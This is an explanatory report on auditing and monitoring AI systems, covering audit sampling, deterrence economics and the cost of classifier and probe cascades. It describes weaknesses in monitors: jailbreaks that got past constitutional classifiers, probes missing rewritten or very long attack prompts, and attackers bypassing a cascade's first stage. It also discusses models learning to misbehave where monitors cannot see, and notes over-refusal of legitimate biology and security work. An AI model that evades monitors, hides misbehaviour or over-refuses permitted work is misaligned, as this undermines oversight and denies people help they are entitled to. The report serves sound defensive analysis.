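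Stratified sampling biases the overall estimate unless the auditor weights each group by its share of all conversations. Suppose agent conversations make up 1 percent of the total. The auditor checks 500 of them and 500 ordinary ones, and finds 20 faults in the first group and one in the second. The unweighted fault rate is 2.1 percent, but the weighted rate is about 0.24 percent.

Risk-based sampling concentrates checks on cases that are more likely to be faulty, as veterinarians do when they test the farms most exposed to an infection. Suppose 0.1 percent of all conversations are faulty, but half of the faulty ones occur in a high-risk group that makes up 2 percent of the traffic. Within that group, 2.5 percent of conversations are faulty. If checks catch 80 percent of the faults they examine, 228 checks in the group give a 99 percent chance of finding at least one fault. A random sample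 of all conversations would need 5,755 checks. At 20 cents a check, sampling the high-risk group reduces the cost from about $1,150 to $46.

The saving depends on having identified the right group. If the supposedly high-risk conversations are no worse than the others, 228 checks have only a 17 percent chance of finding a fault. A clean result is also no evidence about the half of the faults outside the group, which would take about 11,300 more checks to detect with the same confidence. An auditor who checks only suspicious conversations will find faults only there, which makes the original suspicion seem correct. Spending part of the budget on a random sample of the other conversations guards against this, and against people who work out which cases receive less attention.

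### Audits triggered by events

A clean audit becomes less reassuring as the system changes. After each round of tests, veterinarians recalculate the probability that a population is free of infection, including the chance that a new infection has arrived since the last round. An AI auditor could do the same for new versions of a model. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 50 percent chance of a serious fault, and an audit that catches 90 percent of such faults finds nothing. The probability of a fault falls to 9 percent. If each new version then has a 10 percent chance of introducing a fault, the probability rises to 40 percent after four releases without another audit.

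This is a reason to audit when something changes instead of on fixed dates. If faults arrive with new versions, auditing each version on release removes the average wait of *T*/2 from the delay formula. With releases 110 days apart and a recall of 0.9, the expected delay falls from 67 days to 12 without adding any audits. This assumes that a fault missed in one version carries over to the next.

Audits triggered by releases will miss faults that appear between them, such as a new way of misusing an unchanged model. They are also predictable, so a developer can prepare for them. If the developer decides what counts as a new version, it can avoid an audit by describing a large change as a small one. Audits triggered by incidents examine failures that somebody has already noticed, so they will find a much higher fault rate than in the system as a whole and miss failures that nobody noticed.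 Brundage and colleagues' mixed schedule of regular, triggered and continuous checks reduces these problems.

### Choosing audits on a limited budget

So far, the confidence level has been an arbitrary choice, but an auditor can also base it on the money at stake. Meletis and colleagues describe a method that multiplies the probability of missing an infection by the cost of missing it, then adds the cost of testing. The best programme has the lowest total. Researchers have used this method to compare purely visual and traditional inspection of Danish pork for bovine tuberculosis.

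In an invented example, there is a 10 percent chance that one in every 1,000 of an AI system's transcripts is faulty, and overlooking the fault would cost $1 million. Without checks, the expected loss is $100,000. With a recall of 80 percent, the first check reduces that loss by $80, and each further check reduces it by slightly less. The auditor should stop when another check would cost more than it saves. At 20 cents a check, that point comes after about 7,500 checks, which cost $1,500 in total and give a more than 99.7 percent chance of catching the fault if it exists. At $25 a check, it comes after about 1,450 checks, which cost about $36,000 and give a 69 percent chance. If the fault affects one transcript in 100,000 instead, the first check saves 80 cents, so checks at $25 aren't worth buying.

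An auditor with several systems to check can use the same rule by spending each dollar where it reduces the expected loss most. That loss is hard to estimate. Meletis and colleagues say that the consequences of an undetected disease are harder to predict than the cost of testing, and the same is probably true of rare AI failures.

Jones and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to AI. They used their forecasts to divide computing power more efficiently among several models that were searching for ways to make another model misbehave.

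*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) studied nine auditing systems in industries such as aviation, nuclear energy and finance. It recommends that governments first assess how critical an audit is, and only then consider who can do the work efficiently. How critical an audit is depends on the possible harm, the uncertainty about the risk, the difficulty of verification and the sensitivity of the information. Public bodies would take part directly in the most critical model tests, while private auditors could handle more standardised work, such as governance reviews and simple benchmarks, under public supervision.

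This would reserve scarce public experts for the audits where a mistake could do the most harm, but they could still carry out only a limited number. Stein and colleagues estimate that examining one threat could take up to a dozen auditors, and that a large jurisdiction such as the United States might need hundreds of public employees for AI auditing. A public body with 300 auditors could investigate 25 threats at a time if it assigned 12 people to each and gave them no other work. The researchers call their staffing figures rough approximations, and they compared how industries organise audits but did not directly measure how well those audits work.

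## Can penalties make infrequent audits enough?

Large penalties can make infrequent audits enough if the audits are good at finding violations and the violator can pay. A developer that would lose $100 million if an auditor caught it cheating may follow the rules even if it expects an audit only once in five years. But the maximum fines in current laws are often too small for this, and fines hardly deter some of the people who misuse AI models.

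### The deterrence condition

Suppose a developer gains *G* by breaking a rule, for instance by skipping a safety test it had promised to run. An auditor examines the developer with probability *a* and finds the violation with recall *r*. The developer then pays a penalty *F* but keeps the gain. On average, cheating costs it *a* × *r* × *F*, so cheating does not pay if:

***a* × *r* × *F* ≥ *G***

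With a gain of $10 million, a penalty of $100 million and a recall of 0.5, the audit probability has to be at least 20 percent to deter cheating. If an audit costs $1 million, that averages $200,000 a year per developer. If the law caps the penalty at $15 million, no audit probability is high enough, because a cheater who is certain to be audited still pays only $7.5 million on average.

| Penalty | Audit probability needed, recall 0.5 | Audit probability needed, recall 0.25 |
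|---|---|---|
| $15 million | impossible | impossible |
| $20 million | 100 percent | impossible |
| $50 million | 40 percent | 80 percent |
| $100 million | 20 percent | 40 percent |
| $1 billion | 2 percent | 4 percent |

A regulator that can also take back the gain can deter cheating with fewer audits. With the $15 million cap, the cheater would then lose $25 million in total, and an 80 percent audit probability would be enough. However, nobody can take back a head start over competitors.

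False accusations weaken deterrence because honest developers then pay penalties too. If audits wrongly penalise 10 percent of the honest developers they examine, *r* in the condition falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and the $100 million penalty requires a 25 percent audit probability.

The condition also assumes that auditors look in the right place. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and detects 80 percent of the deficiencies in those 8. The chance of finding a particular deficiency is 32 percent in one audit and 68.6 percent over three. The book recommends improving detection instead of adding auditors, since automated checks cost almost nothing to repeat. But in its example, perfect detection would raise the chance of finding the deficiency in one audit only to 40 percent, while inspecting all 20 controls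 would raise it to 80 percent.

### Rare checks and heavy penalties

The idea of replacing checks with penalties comes from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumes that people commit an offence when they expect it to benefit them more than anything else they could do. Society's loss is the harm from offences plus the cost of catching and punishing offenders. Fines add little to this loss because someone else receives the money, whereas prison harms the prisoner and costs the public money.

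If offenders care only about the average outcome, halving the chance of conviction and doubling the punishment leaves the number of offences unchanged and saves money on police and courts. The cheapest policy is therefore to convict very few offenders and punish them very severely. Becker didn't think real offenders behave this way. Studies of seven serious crimes in the United States had found that the chance of conviction usually affected crime more than the size of the punishment did. In Becker's model, this means offenders like risk, in which case it is worth paying for a higher chance of catching them. Judges and juries may also refuse to convict if the punishment seems too harsh.

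AI developers may behave like Becker's risk-takers for a different reason. The owners of a limited-liability company can lose only what they have invested, so they keep all the profit from a successful gamble but bear only part of a very large loss.

### Random checks and rewards

*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies contracts in which one side knows a fact that the other must pay to check, as when a firm knows its earnings and an investor doesn't. If the investor checks only when the firm claims it can't pay in full, the contract looks like an ordinary loan with an audit at bankruptcy. Checking every such claim is wasteful, because checking them at random can also keep the firm honest.

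Suppose the firm owes $20 million if it earns $30 million, but only $5 million if it earns $10 million. After a good year, an honest firm keeps $10 million. A firm that falsely claims a bad year keeps $25 million, unless the investor checks and takes everything. If *a* is the probability of a check, the firm gains nothing by lying when 25 × (1 − *a*) is at most 10, so the investor needs to check only 60 percent of the claims of a bad year. Townsend notes that the audit probability could fall almost to zero if the punishment could be severe enough. In this example the punishment can't be that severe, since the firm has only $30 million to lose.

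For AI, this suggests concentrating audits on claims that benefit the developer, such as a claim that a model is too weak to need extra safeguards. A developer that reports a dangerous capability and accepts the safeguards has less reason to lie. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) also finds that an auditor who can check only a fixed number of claims should target random audits and adjust what claimants receive. If a regulator can afford two audits a year and five of ten developers claim an exemption, drawing only from those five instead of all ten raises each one's chance of an audit from 20 to 40 percent.

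Rewards can help when the law limits penalties. Mookherjee and Png (1989), in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*, showed that in very general circumstances a tax authority should audit some reports at random and reward taxpayers whose reports prove truthful. A reward *R* for passing an audit adds to the penalty, because a cheater whom the audit catches loses the reward as well:

***a* × *r* × (*F* + *R*) ≥ *G***

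In the example with the $15 million cap, a $5 million reward for passing would be just enough to deter cheating if an audit were guaranteed. The regulator would owe $5 million to every developer that passed, several times the cost of the audit. Faster approval of the developer's next model might be a cheaper reward.

### When the auditor also has a choice

So far, the auditor has audited with a fixed probability. In an inspection game, the auditor also decides whether an audit is worthwhile. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys this branch of game theory, which researchers have applied to problems including arms control, tax evasion and fare evasion.

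Suppose an audit costs $1 million and has a 50 percent chance of catching a violation, and catching one saves the public $50 million. If the developer never cheated, the auditor would save money by not auditing, but then the developer could cheat safely. If the auditor always audited, the developer would stop cheating and the audits would be a waste. The only stable outcome is for both to act at random. The auditor audits 20 percent of the time, which makes the developer indifferent between cheating and complying. The developer cheats 4 percent of the time, which makes the auditor indifferent between auditing and not auditing, because the expected benefit of an audit (0.04 × 0.5 × $50 million) equals its $1 million cost.

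If the penalty doubles to $200 million, the audit probability falls to 10 percent, but the developer still cheats 4 percent of the time. Tsebelis (1990) used this kind of model to argue that harsher penalties often have no effect on crime, because the police respond by checking less. Cheaper audits do reduce cheating, which falls to 2 percent if an audit costs $500,000.

Economists dispute how far this result applies to real offenders. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) calls it misleading, especially for tax evasion, and argues that the two sides' payoffs are not independent. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) re-examines the result with evolutionary game theory.

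An auditor can avoid the problem by committing to an audit probability in advance. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, analysed an inspector who can announce the odds before the other side acts. The deterrence condition then applies again, and a 20 percent chance of an audit is enough. But Pollrich (2017), in *Mediated audits*, points out that the auditor may no longer benefit from auditing once the other side has given its information, and that outsiders can hardly tell whether somebody is following a random policy. A public lottery with a budget set aside beforehand would reduce both problems.

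The lottery also has to leave some risk after each visit. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) studies an inspector with a limited number of visits. If there is one visit in twelve months and the penalty equals the gain, the best schedule gives each of the first eleven months a 1-in-13 chance of the visit and the last month a 2-in-13 chance. After the visit, the other side can cheat without being caught for the rest of the year. A separate 1-in-12 draw each month also averages one visit a year, but the developer would never know it was safe. The safe period after a visit matters less if the auditor can find old violations in stored records, which von Stengel's model does not allow.

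### A test in Indonesian villages

The economist Benjamin Olken tested the effect of audit probability in an experiment published in 2007. More than 600 Indonesian villages were about to build roads with public money, and each normally had about a 4 percent chance of a government audit. Olken chose some villages at random, and officials told them before construction began that they were certain to be audited. Engineers later dug samples from the finished roads, estimated what the materials and labour should have cost, and compared this with what the villages said they had spent.

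About 28 percent of the reported spending was missing in villages with the usual odds of an audit. Guaranteeing an audit reduced this by about eight percentage points, so making audits 25 times as likely removed less than a third of the missing money. One likely reason is that the government's auditors mostly found breaches of procedure, which rarely prove theft. In the deterrence condition, *a* rose to 1 while *r* × *F* stayed low. Officials in the villages with guaranteed audits also gave more of the road jobs to their relatives, so some of the corruption may have moved to a form that the audits were less likely to catch.

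### What breaks the result

A penalty can't exceed what the violator can pay, and AI could cause harm far beyond that. Suppose a developer worth $5 billion saves $10 million by skipping a safeguard, which adds a 0.1 percent chance of a $50 billion disaster. The expected harm is $50 million, but the developer can lose at most $5 billion, so its own expected loss is only $5 million, less than it saves. This is a good argument for audits, because an auditor can penalise the missing safeguard before any disaster. If annual audits catch half of violations (a recall of 0.5), a $20 million penalty would be enough, and the developer could easily afford it.

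Slow enforcement weakens a penalty's deterrent effect. To a developer that discounts future money by 20 percent a year, the $100 million penalty is worth only about $40 million today if it falls due in five years, so the audit probability has to rise from 20 to 50 percent. For some violations, a late finding is of little use whatever the fine. *Timely inspection and deterrence* analyses cases in which an agreement fails its purpose unless inspectors detect a violation within a critical time. If a developer publishes a dangerous model for anyone to download, that time has largely run out by the next day.

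Heavier penalties also give developers more reason to bribe auditors. A developer facing a $100 million penalty would gain from paying its auditor $20 million to remove the finding, and the auditor might earn only $1 million for the audit itself. A developer that chooses its own auditor may not need to bribe it, since Stein and colleagues expect such auditors to be lenient in the hope of being hired again.

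Announced visits reduce recall because staff can tidy records, switch a filter back on or prepare for interviews. If preparation hides half of what the auditor would have found, the required audit probability doubles to 40 percent. If recall falls below 10 percent, a $100 million penalty won't deter a violation worth $10 million to the violator, even when an audit is certain to happen. Surprise visits and logs that staff can't alter both help.

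### How far do the maximum fines go?

Under the European Union's AI Act, a provider of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. If audits have a recall of 0.5, meaning they catch half of violations, an audit probability of about 7 percent would deter this developer from a violation worth €10 million. A developer with a turnover below €500 million faces a maximum fine of €15 million. At the same recall, its expected fine would be at most €7.5 million, so no audit probability would deter it from the same violation.

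The gain may also be much larger than €10 million. The developer with a €10 billion turnover takes in about €830 million a month. If skipping tests let it release a model early, and the early release was worth a tenth of a month's turnover, the audit probability would have to be about 55 percent to deter it, and higher still if the developer expected less than the maximum fine.

Tying fines to turnover makes sense if larger companies gain more from cheating. In *Reflections on Optimal Punishment*, Friedman (1981) asks whether the rich should pay higher fines. One common rule sets the expected penalty equal to the harm, regardless of who caused it, while another sets it just high enough to deter. Friedman derives both from a broader rule that also counts the cost of changing the level of punishment.

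American fines are much lower. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. With a recall of 0.5, a $1 million fine can deter only gains of up to $500,000, even if an audit is certain. A developer could save more than that by skipping a $1 million audit. Fines for several violations could add up, and bad publicity or lost contracts might cost more than the fine.

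Having to fix the problem an audit finds is also a penalty. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models an audit that checks whether a company has properly removed people's data from an AI model. A company that fails pays a fine and has to complete the removal, which makes the model perform worse. For a large developer, withdrawing a model for a month could cost far more than any fixed fine in California or New York.

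Fines are a weaker deterrent for customers who misuse models. In the United States, the general maximum fine for an individual convicted of a federal felony is $250,000, or twice the gain or loss from the crime if that is higher. Suppose monitoring detects 80 percent of the customers who use a model for fraud, but courts convict only one in 100 of those. With a fine of $250,000, each customer who commits fraud faces an expected fine of $2,000. Prison adds to the deterrent, but courts can imprison only the few they convict. A developer can close an account without going to court, but a customer who can open another one under a false name loses little.

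Blocking the harmful answer works better than a penalty because it removes the gain, so the developer doesn't have to identify or punish anyone. It is also the only useful response to someone who wants to build a weapon and doesn't care about fines or prison.

### Why a model's own behaviour is different

Applying the condition to an AI model's own behaviour requires something that counts as a penalty for the model, and what that would be is disputed. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) treats a model and its auditor as players in an inspection game. As in Tsebelis's version, a larger penalty for the model lowers the audit probability, while the model's chance of behaving well depends only on the auditor's payoffs. The equations work for any penalty value, but they don't establish what that value would correspond to in a real model.

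The nearest equivalent to a fine may be a lower reward during training. But a lower reward changes how the model tends to behave, whereas a fine gives a company a reason to act differently without changing the company itself. If training lowers the reward only when a monitor detects misbehaviour, the model may learn to misbehave less or to misbehave in ways the monitor misses, since both avoid the lower reward. The number of flags would fall in either case, so a decline doesn't show which has happened.

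The threat of being shut down or retrained after release could deter a model only if it had lasting goals and acted on predictions of what would happen to it. Researchers disagree about how well this describes current models. A model with such goals would also have a reason to avoid detection. Until someone can measure a deterrent effect, developers have to base how often they check a model's actions on the harm an unchecked action could do, without assuming that the threat of an audit will prevent any of it.

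## How cheaply can every interaction be screened?

Screening every exchange for one narrow kind of misuse can add about 1 percent to the cost of running a model, according to Anthropic. The system it described in January 2026 looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An earlier system from 2025 added 23.7 percent. Most of the saving came from sending fewer exchanges to expensive classifiers and from reusing calculations the model had already made.

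### The first system

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used one classifier to screen the user's message and another to screen the model's answer. Both were language models trained on artificial examples that another model wrote from a list of rules about what to allow and block. The answer classifier gave a new score after every token, so the system could stop an answer partway through.

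The first prototype used classifiers as large as the model they protected, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic. An improved version used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and screened only for help with chemical weapons. It blocked more than 95 percent of a set of artificial attacks, compared with 14 percent for the model alone. The researchers estimated this version's 23.7 percent monitoring overhead by applying a cost per token to a sample of real queries, assuming efficient software with caching.

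The improved version refused about 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000, a rise of 0.38 percentage points that Anthropic noted was not statistically significant. Refusals increased more on questions about chemistry. When the researchers used the same method with rules for all four kinds of weapon, the system wrongly refused about 1.74 percent of ordinary traffic.

Attackers could still get through with enough effort. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try, and the 339 participants who had some success spent about 3,700 hours on it. One of them found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all forbidden questions in a field, and used it to get detailed answers to all eight test questions.

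### The exchange classifier

Anthropic replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which reads the question and answer together to catch answers that look harmless on their own. This cost about 50 percent more than the pair, because a model the size of Haiku now had to read the answers, which a smaller model had done before. If the pair added 23.7 percent to the cost of the protected model, the exchange classifier would add about 36 percent.

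Anthropic paid people to attack both designs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* counts a "high-risk vulnerability" when one attack gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions and each answer is at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. Attackers found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the pair and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier's rate was about half the pair's, but the numbers are small. If both designs were equally easy to break, the exchange classifier would still do this well about a quarter of the time by chance.

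### The cascade formula

In a cascade, the average cost of screening one exchange is:

**cost = first stage + share escalated × second stage**

In Anthropic's first cascade, the first stage cost about a third as much per exchange as the second and escalated about 10 percent of exchanges. If the second stage costs 1 unit per exchange, the cascade costs 0.333 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433 units per exchange. The first stage accounts for 77 percent of that, which matches the share Anthropic reports. Running the second stage on every exchange would cost 2.3 times as much as the cascade.

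The complete system was 5.4 times cheaper than the exchange classifier, because Anthropic also switched to newer models and more efficient software. *Constitutional Classifiers++* attributes a threefold saving to the new second-stage classifier alone. The published figures don't quite agree, since 3 × 2.3 is about 7, not 5.4, so at least one of them is probably a loose approximation.

Many false positives are acceptable at the first stage, because it escalates exchanges rather than refusing them. Anthropic set it to flag the vast majority of attacks from its internal tests. Nearly all of the exchanges it escalated must have been harmless, since the whole system refused only 0.036 percent of traffic.

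According to the same formula, halving the cost of the first stage would have reduced the total cost by 38 percent, while halving the share of escalated exchanges would have reduced it by only 12 percent.

### Linear probes

With a linear probe, the first stage adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model. When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. The probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A high total means the exchange resembles the harmful examples used to set the weights. The model already calculates the activations, so the weighted sum is the only extra computation.

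*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares the computation needed for a probe and for a separate classifier, using Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, which it assumes has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. A probe on all the layers needs one multiplication and one addition per activation, or about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, which is 21,000 times as many.

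A probe is harder to train if it must judge an answer while the model is still writing it. The researchers know whether a whole exchange is harmful, but not at which token the harm begins, and one stray high score could stop a harmless answer. They therefore averaged the scores over 16 tokens. In training, they also gave most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, so it could score a harmless opening as harmless even if the exchange later became dangerous.

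On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the best probe let about 1.4 percent of attacks succeed, nearly matching a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Averaging the probe's and the classifier's scores worked better than using either alone or combining two classifiers. The probe's scores were less correlated with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores were with each other, so one could more often catch attacks the other missed.

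### Probes, retrained layers and separate classifiers

As a middle option between a probe and a separate classifier, the developer can copy the last layer or layers of the protected model and retrain the copy to recognise harmful text. The copy takes the protected model's activations as input, so only the copied layers have to run twice.

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares all three approaches. The researchers trained them on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons, and tested them on about 6,500 harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones. The costs below are percentages of the cost of running the protected model.

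| Method | Computing cost | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers, four sizes | 0.6, 2, 9 and 25 percent | Better with size |
| Probe, average over the whole prompt | 0.1 percent (illustrative) | Worse than the smallest classifier |
| Probe, highest running average | 0.1 percent (illustrative) | Between the 2 and 9 percent classifiers |
| Probe, after adding a question about harm to the prompt | 3 percent | Between the 2 and 9 percent classifiers |
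| One retrained layer | 4.25 percent (illustrative) | About the same as the 25 percent classifier |

The researchers call three of these costs illustrative because the real ones depend on confidential details of the model. The table therefore shows which methods are cheap more reliably than it shows exactly how cheap they are. One layer clearly costs far less than a separate model, but the table's sixfold saving is uncertain.

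The two cheapest probes differ only in how they combine the scores of individual tokens. One averages the scores over the whole text, so a few dangerous sentences in a long prompt hardly change the result. The other computes a running average and keeps its highest value. The running average gives most weight to the latest tokens, so it rises when the model reaches the dangerous sentences.

Cunningham and colleagues also tried each method as the first stage of a cascade, with a full-size classifier as the second. The running-average probe and the single retrained layer both reduced the cost more than tenfold with little loss of detection. The probe was the better choice when the whole cascade had to cost less than 5 percent of the full-size classifier. However, the researchers generated about 4,000 of the harmful test prompts by altering a fixed set of questions, and the other 2,500 or so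 came from people trying to defeat other classifiers. The results therefore don't show how well these methods work against someone who targets them.

### The production system

Anthropic's 2026 system uses a probe as the first stage. If the probe's score is high enough, the exchange goes to a classifier based on Haiku 4.5, and the final decision weights the two scores nearly equally. Anthropic tried this on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025 in a "shadow deployment", which normally means that a system makes decisions without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of the traffic to the classifier.

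*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four designs, with the cost of the original pair of classifiers set at 100:

| Design | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate question and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073 percent |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038 percent |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036 percent |
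| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050 percent |

The production system costs about 40 times less than the exchange classifier, and the cascade formula gives the same answer. If the cascade of two classifiers costs 27.8 and that is 0.433 times the cost of its second stage, running the second stage on everything would cost about 64. The production system's second stage is also based on Haiku 4.5, so with a nearly free probe and 5.5 percent of exchanges escalated, its total should be 0.055 × 64, or 3.5. The published figures are therefore consistent with one another, though all of them come from Anthropic.

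Anthropic's announcement puts the overhead at roughly 1 percent "if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic". The table gives a similar figure, since 3.5 percent of the original 23.7 percent overhead is 0.8 percent. But the test used Sonnet 4.5, which belongs to a smaller and less expensive line of models than Opus. If Sonnet costs a third as much to run as Opus (an invented ratio), the same classifiers would add about 3 percent to the cost of running Sonnet.

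Anthropic reports that refusals fell by 87 percent, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent, but the 0.38 percent comes from the small 2025 sample, in which the rise in refusals could have been due to chance. Anthropic's own version of the old design refused 0.073 percent of live traffic, and the drop from that rate is only about a third. Both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. At a million exchanges a day, the final design would refuse 500, some of which may be justified, and its second stage would read 55,000.

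Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. That is encouraging, but the previous design is a reason for caution. Paid attackers also failed to find one method that made that design answer all the questions in full detail, but experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for it, using substantial effort and automated tools.

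The 1 percent figure excludes the fixed cost of these tests, as well as the cost of training the classifiers and of any staff who review flagged cases. The bounties, at least, were small for a company of Anthropic's size. A two-month programme that tested the first prototype paid out $95,000, and later programmes offered up to $35,000 for a successful attack.

### Google and OpenAI

Google has reported similar savings on a harder problem. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes for detecting requests to help with cyberattacks, and say that Google DeepMind has used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini. A probe alone cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model classifier, and its error rate was comparable when each kind of error was weighted by severity.

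Google's cascade uses the probe's classification when the probe's score is below a low threshold or above a high one, and sends the remaining prompts to a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as that model, the cascade made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Because the probe costs almost nothing, the formula implies that Flash classified about 2 percent of the prompts, assuming they were of typical length. Error was lowest when Flash received 8 percent of the prompts, which by the same reasoning would cost about a twelfth as much as using Flash for everything. The error bars are wide, so the ranking of these options is uncertain.

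Cyberattacks are hard to screen for because defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7 percent of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7 percent of harmless questions about security. It missed 8.6 percent of short attack prompts and 42 percent of those that another model had rewritten to look innocent. Flash, a more expensive check, still missed 21 percent of the rewritten prompts.

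Long prompts caused even larger failures. A simple probe that averaged its scores missed 99 percent of attacks in very long prompts, many of them hundreds of thousands of tokens long. The selected probe, which relies on the most suspicious short passage, missed 3 percent. Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked, but made training 22 times as expensive.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports a much higher overhead, with safety reasoning using as much as 16 percent of total computing in some launches. If that total includes the safety reasoning, it adds about 19 percent to the computing used for everything else. This computing runs a model that reads a written policy and reasons about whether the content breaks it. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers first select the relevant content, so this is also a cascade.

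OpenAI's 16 percent is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 1 percent, because it is the highest figure among several launches and OpenAI's system covers many more kinds of content, including images and video. OpenAI says it often begins a launch with stricter rules and more computing, then adjusts the rules as it learns about the risks. The advantage of the more compute-intensive method is that staff can change the policy without retraining a classifier.

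### Wider screening and more false positives

Anthropic's refusal rate of 0.05 percent applies to a narrow set of forbidden topics. The company blocks a much wider range of requests for Claude Fable 5, a more capable model it released in June 2026. This range includes a "safety margin" of harmless and low-risk requests that are close to dangerous ones, which Anthropic made larger than for earlier models. In biology, it accepted that there would be many false positives because misuse could be catastrophic. Anthropic sent blocked requests to a less capable model.

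*Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis found about 8 percent of the tasks in its main set of tests went to the weaker model, mostly because of science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100 percent of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Ordinary users ask fewer such questions, so their refusal rate was probably much lower.

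Anthropic also restricted how people could use Fable 5 to develop other advanced language models. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while the company refined those classifiers. Anthropic says it is still working to make the safeguards on Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, more precise. The computing may have stayed cheap throughout, but the monitoring overhead doesn't measure the burden on biologists and security researchers.

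Covering more kinds of harm also uses more computing. If a developer ran ten systems like Anthropic's, each screening for a different kind of harm and escalating a different 5.5 percent of traffic, the overhead would rise to about 10 percent and refusals to 0.5 percent. One second-stage classifier that covered several kinds of harm could reduce the overhead, but only if it remained equally accurate on all of them.

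Accuracy is harder to achieve when a monitor screens for harm in general. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models* describes a monitor by Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, who allowed it to stop up to 20 percent of harmless outputs. It caught 99.5 percent of the harmful outputs in one collection but only 32 percent of the harmful conversations in another. A different model produced the scores for each collection, which may explain part of the gap. A 20 percent false positive rate would be unacceptable for a system that blocks answers.

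### Weak first stages and unverifiable figures

A cascade can't catch what its first stage misses. If the first stage catches 90 percent of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95 percent of the ones it receives, the cascade catches 85.5 percent. A better second stage could raise this to 90 percent at most.

An attacker who learns how to make the first stage of a cascade confident that a request is harmless never faces the second. This weakness may not show on fixed test data, where Cunningham and colleagues found that a cascade sometimes did slightly better than its best classifier alone, because the first stage removed some false positives. Anthropic's later tests with paid attackers reduce this worry for its production system, but Kramár and colleagues say their own methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

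A developer could look for such gaps by also sending a random sample of the other exchanges to the second stage. If escalating 5.5 percent of traffic costs 1 percent of the inference bill, escalating a random 1 percent more would add about 0.2 percent to the bill. The sample could reveal a weakness that many attackers were using, but it would rarely catch an isolated dangerous exchange.

Probes also require access to the model's internal activations. The developer has this access, and so does anyone who runs an open model on their own machines. A customer or auditor who sees only the text has to pay for a separate monitor to read every token. Each probe works only with the model it was trained on, so a developer has to train and test a new one for every new model.

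Outsiders can check some published claims by counting refusals on their own prompts, as the testers of Fable 5 did, and by trying to break the system. They can't measure refusals across real traffic or confirm what the classifiers cost, since *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives only relative costs and Cunningham and colleagues withheld the details behind their cost figures. METR's staff at Anthropic might be able to check the computing costs but, without access to customer data, couldn't confirm how many refused requests were harmless.

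## When does human attention become the limit on continuous monitoring?

Human attention becomes the limit when a monitor raises more flags than qualified people can read, which can happen even if the monitor is very accurate. Suppose a service handles 100 million exchanges a day and its monitor flags 0.05 percent of them, the same share that Anthropic's production classifiers refused. At five minutes each, reading the 50,000 daily flags would take about 4,170 hours, or 520 eight-hour shifts. The service would need about 860 reviewers if each worked 220 days a year, and at an assumed rate of $100 an hour they would cost about $152 million a year. Anthropic's system avoids this cost because it refuses automatically, but a developer that wants to investigate the users behind the flags would find the cost harder to avoid.

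Reviewers would spend nearly all of that reading on false alarms. If one exchange in a million is harmful, the service receives 100 harmful ones a day, and a monitor with a recall of 90 percent flags 90 of them, so only one flag in 556 is real. A reviewer who reads 96 cases per shift would see a real one about once every six shifts. It's hard to stay alert for something so rare. Supervisors would also struggle to notice if a reviewer stopped reading the cases, because someone who dismissed every one would be right 99.8 percent of the time.

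The developer can put a second, more thorough AI check between the monitor and the reviewers. The last row of the table shows the result if this check dismisses 98 percent of the false flags and keeps 95 percent of the real ones.

| What people read | Cases a day | Eight-hour shifts | Real cases among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every flag | 50,000 | 521 | 90 |
| A random tenth of the flags | 5,000 | 52 | 9 |
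| Flags that the second AI check keeps | 1,084 | 11 | about 86 |

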